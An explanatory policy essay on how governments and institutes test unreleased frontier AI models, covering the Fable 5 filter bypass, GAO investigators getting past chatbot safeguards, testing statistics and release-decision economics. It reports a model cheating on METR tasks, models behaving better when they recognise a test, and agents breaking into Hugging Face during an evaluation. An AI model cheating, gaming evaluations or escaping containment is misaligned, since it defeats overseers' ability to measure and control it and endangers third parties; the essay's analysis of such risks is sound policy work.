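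Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same demonstration on eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could do it. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

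On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The usual figure of 18 days offline is therefore about right for Fable 5, but some American users got Mythos 5 back after two weeks.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new filters and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is reporting a verdict on its own product, so its account warrants some skepticism. If it is roughly right, the department halted a model even though its own testers thought highly of the safeguards.

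Officials may still have been right to act first and investigate afterwards, since a bypass was reported within days of the launch. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the order by saying that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was justified. When the controls ended, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his office had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI, which are two different aims. Anthropic was also then suing the Pentagon over being labelled a supply-chain risk. The lawsuit may have had no bearing on the directive, but a published finding from a tester outside the government would have shown whether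 the safety concerns were enough to justify it.

An international tester could have examined the bypass and told other governments whether their citizens had lost access for a good reason, though it could not have cancelled the order. It could also be useful in the opposite case, where a government approves a dangerous model because its maker matters to the economy.

### Sovereignty and secrets

The United States objects to any global authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He said that America's elected representatives would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people.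 MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him as saying that a good future "will not be secured by a global regulator". He had made the same argument in India in February, when he warned against bureaucracy and centralised control, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

Accountability is a serious concern, because voters can remove a government that bans a useful model for a silly reason, but they can't remove an international inspector. Kratsios can also point to some American activity, including work with the companies on testing and clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities.

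His advice to other countries is harder to follow than it sounds. Australia's parliament can regulate what is sold in Australia, but not a test environment in San Francisco from which an agent might escape. The June directive also reached well beyond Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the controls could cover any internal tool that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. If one government can switch off software in offices around the world, other countries have some reason to want a say in when it does.

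Most of the 2026 proposals would leave the release decision with governments. A body that tests Larch and reports the result takes no power from Congress. Kratsios might reply that such bodies grow, and that a published "fail" would put heavy pressure on an elected government. He would probably be right about the pressure, since creating it is much of the purpose.

Secrecy is a more practical problem. An inspector who examines Larch might learn how the company trained it or steal the weights. The test results are sensitive too, because attackers could use a list of the systems Larch can break into to choose targets. Some of a world body's staff would come from states that Washington regards as rivals, and Beijing would have the same worry about American inspectors examining Chinese models.

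Testers can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the company's own computers and reporting only a summary. They don't need a copy of the weights to find out whether a model will help someone break into a computer system. But a rival can learn something even from a summary, and the White House was reluctant to let Britain go first. Secrecy is a strong reason to keep the group of inspectors small, but a much weaker reason to exclude outside inspectors.

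### Slow bargaining, capture and unequal voice

Companies release frontier models faster than states negotiate agreements. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later, while 72news.ru reported that UN talks on regulating AI weapons had been postponed to 2028. Agreements that need every state's consent also tend to contain only what the most reluctant state will accept.

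States could speed up updates by negotiating the institution once and letting its technical staff revise the tests. Governments would still negotiate who may enter a company and how to share results, but the staff would choose next year's cyber benchmark. The reluctant states would still have to be persuaded to accept the founding agreement.

Some also fear that the wrong people will end up running the body. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Scientific Panel in February, the American delegate Lauren Lovelace objected that authoritarian regimes could influence international bodies and use them to spread surveillance, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. She also complained that the selection process was opaque. António Guterres answered that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review.

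Companies could capture a testing body more quietly. They have the models and the computing power, and they employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. National institutes face the same problem. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give the US government a large allocation of computing power for testing and research, along with staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. Such help may be necessary, but it makes a tester dependent on the company under test. One company would find it harder to capture a body funded by many states, but a bloc of states could do so more easily by voting together on its budget and senior appointments. Publishing the body's methods and having a second team repeat the important tests would help guard against both kinds of capture.

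Poorer states also object that they may have little real say in a "global" body. Zambia abstained in the November vote on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. The problem would be worse in an inspectorate, since most of its experts would probably come from countries that already have testers. Paying for delegates and training testers in more countries would help. The proposed body also has to be compared with what poorer states have today. In June the White House chose which organisations got Mythos 5 back, and all of them were American.

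### What governments did in 2026

The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level week in September mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The same week, France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on frontier AI. It argued that AI is a question of international security because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Council that no single actor should dominate AI.

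China disagreed with Kratsios and called for limits and close cooperation on safety. According to the Russian technology site CNews, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". He evidently meant the United States.

China has also proposed an institution of its own. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. Beijing presented it as a way to spread AI to developing countries and better align national rules and technical standards. The original proposal did not include inspecting unreleased models, Chinese or foreign. Accascina, who wants both powers inside a testing system, sees little willingness in either to open its laboratories.

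The two governments did agree on something narrower. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If an agent escaped in Shanghai and headed for American servers, an official could use the channel to warn Washington before anyone mistook it for an attack. The channel could be more useful than most UN texts, because the two countries build nearly all frontier models. But it doesn't let either side test the other's models, and it doesn't include Australia.

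Russia took its case to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters. In late November the committee approved a Russian draft on the Panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. There were 47 abstentions according to the UN press release that EconoTimes cites, or 42 according to Russian outlets. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia, and Brazil, India and China voted for it.

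The draft would confirm the UN as a forum for governments to discuss how civilian AI can serve development, according to EconoTimes. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the draft opposes the concentration of AI in a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing nations and excludes military uses. Neither account of the draft mentions testing models before release.

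The 57 votes against the draft were therefore not votes against international testing. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and Britain said it lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway also voted no, although its prime minister had helped launch the September leaders' call, which the European Commission also backed. So the Europeans rejected this text even though they want stronger international checks. Russia wants a larger UN role but has not asked for inspectors.

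### One world body, a club or mutual recognition

A single world body would have the best claim to speak for everyone, including the 191 states Accascina worries about. But the objections about secrecy and slow bargaining apply most strongly to it, and the United States rejects it outright. The UN could set one up without the United States, but that body would have no right to see Larch.

A club of willing states could start sooner. The signatories of the September call might form one, as might Canada and its allies. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to make it the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Allies can share secrets they would not give to a world body, and a club can admit new members once its methods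 work.

Most of the possible members, however, don't build frontier models. Without the United States, a club would have to ask American companies for access or use its members' markets as leverage. A host state outside the club could also stay lax, leaving a strict host inside it with 0 points to the lax host's 6, as in the top right corner of the payoff table. A club that included the United States would cover far more of the frontier but would still miss the Chinese models, some of which people anywhere can download.

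Mutual recognition is a less demanding option. National institutes would keep testing models, but each would accept the others' results if the tests followed agreed methods. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a system like this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical using the common guidelines and required quality controls, other members must accept the data. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical.

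For Larch, this would mean that Japan and Canada would accept AISI's results, so the company wouldn't have to repeat the same tests for every government. That would make strict testing cheaper and reduce the temptation to be lax. It also fits Kratsios's preference for national regulation better than the other proposals do, because it wouldn't create a global regulator. The institutes could build on their existing network.

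Countries without an institute would gain less, though they could rely on results that several governments had accepted. The system would also be only as independent as its members. If CAISI alone tested Larch, every other country would be accepting a result from an agency of the government that issued the June directive. A sensible rule would require tests by institutes in two different countries before other countries had to accept the result. For American models, Washington would have to give at least one foreign institute access before release. It has given Britain access since October, on terms that Narayan himself won't call permanent.

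## How an unreleased model is tested, and what the result shows

Before Japan accepts a British test of Larch, its officials need to know not only the score but also which version of Larch the British testers had, what they could do with it, how long they had and what they counted as a success. The company makes some of these choices before testing starts, and a different choice can produce a reassuring result instead of an alarming one.

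### The agreement

An evaluation of Larch starts with an agreement, because neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to see an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in October 2026, after the American block ended, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements.

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted at the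 time that the government had not disclosed their detailed terms or said what it would do about a bad result.

Trump's executive order of 2 June added a second route. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way to measure a model's hacking ability. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the three agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for testing such models. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the order bars officials from using it to make clearance compulsory. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the framework was meant for models with a big jump in hacking ability, not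 for every new version.

The order gave no specifics on safety testing, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that officials finished the framework by early August and that its tests cover only hacking. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). More than a month later, the White House had not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether Larch would be covered, or what it would have to do to pass.

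### The version and the access

The company next decides which version of Larch to submit for testing. During training, engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and a later checkpoint may be considerably more capable than an earlier one. If the company wants results before launch day, it may have to submit a checkpoint that it is still improving.

The tester also has to decide whether to leave the safeguards against misuse on. Suppose Larch refuses to write an attack on a hospital's network. The tester doesn't know whether Larch lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. If a filter stopped it, a criminal who gets past the filter could use Larch to write the attack. To learn both what Larch can do and how well its filters work, the tester needs one version with the filters and one without. NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

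| Access | What testers can do with Larch | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers, as a customer would | Abilities that the filters hide |
| Safeguards removed | Measure what Larch can do when nothing blocks it | How Larch behaves in the company's own work |
| Internal records | Read logs of that work, training details and the company's own test results | Anything the company didn't record or doesn't hand over |
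| Staff inside the company | Watch Larch from training onwards, question engineers and choose which records to read | Less, though people who work beside the company's staff for years may come to think like them |

The right level of access depends on the danger. Queries and an unfiltered version are probably enough to find out whether Larch could help a criminal with an intrusion. They aren't enough to find out whether Larch has ever tried to get around a restriction while working as an agent for the company's own engineers, because evidence of that would be in the logs. Dario Amodei's proposal for evaluators with "employee-like access" addresses this second danger.

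Testers may also need classified information. To judge whether a model's answer about a chemical weapon is correct, someone has to know the correct answer, and governments classify much of that knowledge. CAISI's agreements allow it to test in classified environments, and it convenes a group called TRAINS, whose members come from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. A foreign institute or a UN unit would find it hard to assemble similar expertise.

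Private testers depend even more on the company's goodwill. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that METR gets early access to models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from the companies it works with. Organisations without such a relationship often can't get full access. Hatheway also doubts CAISI's independence, since the agency describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the government. A tester that depends on a company for future access has a reason to soften its findings, though this doesn't mean that either body does so.

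### Time and money

An early draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final version gave it 30. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release, and said lawyers had told him these were calendar days. Federal News Network describes access 30 days before release, while Business Standard describes 30 days as the maximum. If 30 days is the maximum, a company could offer a week and still be within the framework.

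Thirty days is enough to run tests the institute has already built, but it is a short time to notice something odd about Larch, design and run a new test for it, and ask the company to explain the result.

CAISI has little money for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of AISI, its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put AISI's budget at around $80 million. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, says CAISI has $15 million and argues that Congress should provide at least $100 million. On either figure, the United States, which has most of the frontier companies, spends far less on its testers than Britain, which has no major developer.

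The American institute has had other troubles in 2026. Its new director lost the job within days in April, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The government also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News reports that officials there have recently been answering informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could now affect the findings, while others hope the president's attention will bring more money.

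### The tasks and the scoring

AISI's best-known hacking test is a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The model starts outside the network and has to take full control of it, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Shorter puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to use many skills in sequence, and an early mistake can spoil the later steps.

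In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all 10. It also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The average of 22 steps matters for judging the danger. A model that stops after step 22 fails by the strict count, but a criminal who knows how to do step 23 could do it himself and hand the work back. But nobody defends the simulated network, and a company with a competent security team might notice the intruder at step 5 and lock it out. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

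Chemistry tests usually look more like an exam. CAISSI and Scale AI have built one called DualChem, with 600 questions about knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried about 30 frontier models on it, and they typically got about half the answers right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best scored around 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. But a score of 67% doesn't by itself show how much a model would help a beginner in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is practical.

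Someone also has to decide what counts as a success, which is hard when a model cheats. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its testers time people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In June 2026 they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated to get some of its answers. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheated attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Another way of treating them gave 71 hours.

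The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same attempts by the same model. None is simply correct. Counting a cheated attempt as a success overstates the model's skill, because the attempt doesn't show that the model could have done the work honestly. But the model might have managed without cheating if the loophole had been closed, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its skill. METR did not consider the figures robust. The cheating may be the more important finding, since a company that puts Larch in charge of its accounts would want to know that Larch takes forbidden shortcuts.

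### The report

After the tests, the testers normally report their findings to the company first, which can then fix a filter or dispute the method before anyone else sees the result. A good report on Larch would include the details another institute needs to repeat the work: the checkpoint, the testers' access, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing power used on each attempt and the scoring rule.

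AISI publishes much of this. CAISI used to publish reports on what leading models could do, including a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals on nine public benchmarks and one internal test. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped. Publishing only how many attempts succeeded, and under what conditions, would give an attacker little help and a foreign government most of what it needs.

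### What three successes in ten can show

Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its 10 attempts (30%), but its real chance of success could be quite different. If that chance is the same on every attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the chance at which three or more successes in 10 would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the chance at which three or fewer would.

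A model with a 7% chance of taking over the network needs about 14 attempts on average, while one with a 65% chance usually succeeds on the first. If AISI had run 100 attempts and 30 had succeeded, the interval would have narrowed to 21–40%.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs when AISI first reported on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in 3 of 10 in AISI's later results.

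| Model on "The Last Ones" | Finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

All four intervals overlap a great deal. The later checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the first on "The Last Ones" and is probably better, especially since it also finished "Cooling Tower", but 10 attempts each on "The Last Ones" are too few to establish that. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes with a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5's 2 and 3 successes also don't show that it improved between reports or that it was weaker than the first Mythos checkpoint.

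A test that finds nothing is harder still to interpret. Suppose testers run Larch *n* times and it never shows the behavior they fear. If the true rate of that behavior is *p*, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3%.

To rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 clean runs. At six hours per run, a single copy of Larch would need more than 20 years to complete them. Finishing within the 30-day window would require 250 copies running day and night. But if customers give Larch a million tasks a day, a behaviour that occurs at that rate will appear about 100 times a day.

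Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Thirty thousand runs give no assurance about how Larch will respond to a request phrased in a way the testers never tried. Testers can run a short, cheap test that many times, but not a long simulated attack, so they have to look for early signs of rare behaviour in other ways, such as reading the logs.

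### How a dangerous model can pass

A false clearance is a test result that passes a dangerous model. Small samples are one cause. If Larch can carry out an attack one time in 10, there is a 35% chance that 10 test attempts will all fail. A criminal who made 50 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers may also do too little to bring out what a model can do. Results depend on the tools they give the model, the instructions they write and the computing power they allow. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model has processed, so readers can see the budget. If AISI stopped Larch early to save money, it would learn only how far Larch gets on that budget. A hostile state with a larger budget might get further. The testers had 30 days, but criminals may spend months improving their methods after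 release.

Some models can tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests. More realistic tests help, as does comparing test results with logs of ordinary use, but neither method is reliable enough to rule out the problem.

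A model that has seen a test during training can do well on it without having the general skill, so Scale and CAISSI kept the DualChem questions away from the models. Having seen the questions makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of ability, but safer than it is in a test of refusals. Larch, for example, might refuse the 200 dangerous requests it has seen before but answer a new one.

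The company can also change Larch after the test, for example by training it further, connecting it to a browser or loosening a filter that annoys customers. After testing two Mythos checkpoints, AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates considerably. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's assurance that the American framework won't apply to incremental version numbers. An institute could reduce the risk by testing the exact version the company plans to sell and requiring a new test after a large change, but this takes more time, which companies don't want to give.

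Testers can also look for the wrong danger. Under the American framework, Larch could pass because it is poor at hacking and still be very good at explaining how to culture a pathogen. Extra hours of testing don't guarantee that testers will find every weakness in the filters, as the bypass of Fable 5 showed.

### Why imperfect tests are still useful

Testing is still useful, because a single success proves that a model has an ability, even though no number of failures can prove that it lacks one. AISI didn't need a precise success rate to establish that a model could take over its simulated network from start to finish, which nobody had seen a model do before April.

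Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found dangers with an even smaller sample. In the spring of 2026 they covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, which were all already public. They randomly assigned two models to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, but the investigators got past each model's safeguards in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The investigators judged the resulting plans largely viable, although they had also used outside sources and their own experience.

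Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance. The GAO agreed, and also accepted that the results couldn't show which platform was safest. The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the main finding, because a safeguard that fails once for an investigator can fail for somebody else.

A better objection is that success in a test may not lead to real-world harm. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that sceptics made this point about Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks, and no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Defenders patch their systems, companies watch for misuse, and most customers don't want to attack anyone. But the absence of a catastrophe in the first months is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that 10 clean runs are.

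A bad result is therefore usually a good reason to examine Larch more closely, but a pass should reassure people only in proportion to how hard the testers looked for problems. Without a test, ministers would at least know that they were guessing, so a weak test could leave them worse off if they treat every pass as a guarantee.

### Agreement between testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has tried to find out how well institutes can test models together. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Singapore led a second exercise, in which members tested two models in 10 languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 translated requests.

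In the second exercise, the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, so an English test of Larch is weak evidence about what it will do in Telugu. The testers had both people and another AI model grade the answers, and their grades did not always match. Two institutes could therefore report different failure rates for the same answers because one used human graders and the other used an AI model.

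A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The members focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. This was sensible, since an agent can go wrong at any of dozens of steps and testers have to agree on which errors matter. The work was useful preparation for common standards, but the network used models that were already available, so its members did not have to agree about an unreleased model while a launch date approached and a company disputed the result.

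The American and British institutes came closer to that situation in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each used its own set of hacking tasks. Together they tested the model more broadly than either could have alone, but neither could use its percentage scores to confirm or contradict the other's.

Working attacks are the easiest findings for institutes to share. If AISI finds a request that gets past Larch's filters, it can send the request to Tokyo, where testers can try it the same afternoon. The Japanese testers need only the same version of Larch to confirm the result, so they don't have to trust AISI's judgement. They can also check whether the company's repair works.

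Scores are harder to compare across countries. A result of 6 out of 10 means the same thing in Tokyo as in London only if both teams use the same checkpoint, tools, computing budget, time limit and scoring rule. Even then, two careful teams running 10 attempts each will often get different scores by chance. They would do better to pool their attempts, provided they agreed on the set-up beforehand.

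Clean results are the hardest to share because their value depends on how hard the first team tried. If AISI reports that it found nothing, Japan needs a list of what AISI tried, the number of people who worked on it, and some way to judge their skill. When a model has passed, an independent test by a second team may be worth more than the time mutual recognition would save.

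## From a test result to a decision on release

Suppose testers in London and Tokyo both saw Larch take over the practice network in 6 of 10 attempts, and both think there is a 5% chance that it would do serious damage after release. They may still disagree about whether the company should release it, because that also depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or to withhold a safe one.

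### When withholding is the better bet

Let *p* be the probability that Larch is dangerous, *L* the loss if the company releases it and it is dangerous, and *D* the loss if the company withholds it and it is safe. *L* might include hospitals that have to close and savings that disappear. *D* includes the company's lost sales and what customers would have achieved with Larch, such as finding a new medicine sooner.

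Releasing Larch has an expected loss of *pL*, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*. Withholding is better when the first is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Two officials who accept the testers' 5% can therefore reach opposite decisions:

| | Official who thinks *L* = 100*D* | Official who thinks *L* = 4*D* |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from releasing | 5*D* | 0.2*D* |
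| Expected loss from withholding | 0.95*D* | 0.95*D* |
| Withhold if *p* is above | about 1% | 20% |
| Better choice at *p* = 5% | Withhold | Release |

More testing changes *p*, but often not by enough to change the decision. Suppose the testers run another 10 attempts at a different attack. A safe Larch would always fail at it, and a dangerous one would have a 35% chance of failing all 10 times. If all 10 attempts fail, *p* drops from 5% to about 1.8%. The first official should still withhold Larch, and the second would have released it without the extra attempts. The result changes the decision only for an official who thinks *L* is between about 19 and 54 times *D*. Officials would do well to settle on rough values for the losses before they pay for the tests.

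The formula is a simplification. The company could also release Larch only to vetted customers or wait a month, and each option has its own losses. *L* should count only the harm that the release adds, so it is small if criminals can already do the same thing with another model. That is why it mattered that eight other models could repeat the demonstration that caused the trouble over Fable 5.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of the science. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh risks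 to the public against benefits to themselves.

### Whose losses count

If nobody else decides, the company does, and it has a reason to give *L* too little weight relative to *D*. It bears much of *D*, since a model it withholds earns nothing, while most of *L* would fall on people who never bought anything from it. Courts can partly correct this by making companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable even if they have complied with every AI law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes and supports that position, and both men want regulation as well. But a court can't collect more than the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on how the company weighs the very worst outcomes.

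Governments would disagree about the numbers too. The US government might add jobs and a military advantage to *D*, and give less weight to harm in other countries. A poor country might gain more than a rich one from a model it can download and run itself. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. A ban on downloadable models could leave many of the other countries with no advanced AI under their own control. The same countries may have the weakest defences against an attack, so both *L* and *D* could be higher for them.

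In practice, the White House has been choosing for everyone. Sexton says it cut off Fable 5 but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although he considers their capabilities similar. His evidence, a comparison of coding skills, is thin. He also suspects that Anthropic's poor relations with the Pentagon played a part. This is hard to rule out, because the government cited national security without giving details and, according to Sexton, did not explain why it later lifted the restrictions. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than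 a statute.

No existing body has the authority to set *L* and *D* for the world. Governments could instead agree on a threshold for each serious danger before they know whose model will reach it, and leave the testers to estimate *p*. They would still argue about the threshold, but adjusting it later to favour or punish a particular company would be harder. A country that wanted a stricter threshold could apply it to sales in its own market.

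### How a drug gets approved

Hinton's comparison with drug approval is useful because drug regulators make decisions of this kind every week. In the United States, a company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to stop them from starting. The earliest trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers and look for side effects and a safe dose. If they go well, the company tests the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and then on a larger group that may include thousands.

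A drug company pays for the trials of a new drug and has to show that it works and is acceptably safe. FDA staff check the data, inspect factories and sometimes consult outside advisers, but the agency decides. The company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA had not objected within a set period, normally 60 days. The American framework for AI models resembles the older rule, except that it is voluntary.

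Regulators approve cancer drugs with side effects they would not accept in a headache pill, because the untreated disease is worse. In the formula, *D* is very large when patients have no other treatment. Regulators also monitor drugs after approval, because trials miss some side effects. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA had approved it, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

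### Where a model differs from a drug

Much of this procedure would work for Larch. The company has the model, the computing power and most of the relevant staff, so it makes sense for it to produce the evidence and for a regulator to check it. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested something similar in November, when they called for laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. A staged release could replace staged trials. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first, and he wants each decision to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Withdrawing Larch would be easier than withdrawing a drug, provided the company had kept the weights on its own servers.

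Weighing benefit against harm is harder. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as treating adults with a certain kind of heart failure, and can compare its benefits and harms in those patients. Larch has no stated use. One customer might use it to draft contracts and another to break into a bank's computers. Larch can also harm those who never agreed to the risk, such as a hospital attacked by someone using it, whereas a patient can refuse a drug.

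A regulator can also learn less from good test results for a model than from good trial results for a drug. Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Criminals would also spend months looking for ways to make Larch dangerous, which patients don't do with a drug. And the company may change Larch every few weeks, while a pill contains the same molecule for decades.

Speed is the most obvious problem. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about 10 months, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 in under three months. Sexton warns that the agency can take years or even decades, citing a sunscreen ingredient it approved in June 2026 after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. A regulator of frontier models could save time by approving a company's methods for testing and monitoring its models, then checking continuously that the company follows them. The Council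 on Foreign Relations recommends this approach because a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. But a company can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous model.

### Harm before release

Drug regulators control experiments as well as sales. This part of the comparison gets less attention, but it fits the events of 2026 best. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, the kind of test a release-approval rule would require. Such a rule would not have prevented the break-in, and it could make similar accidents more likely by requiring more of these tests, unless another rule covered how companies contain models during testing.

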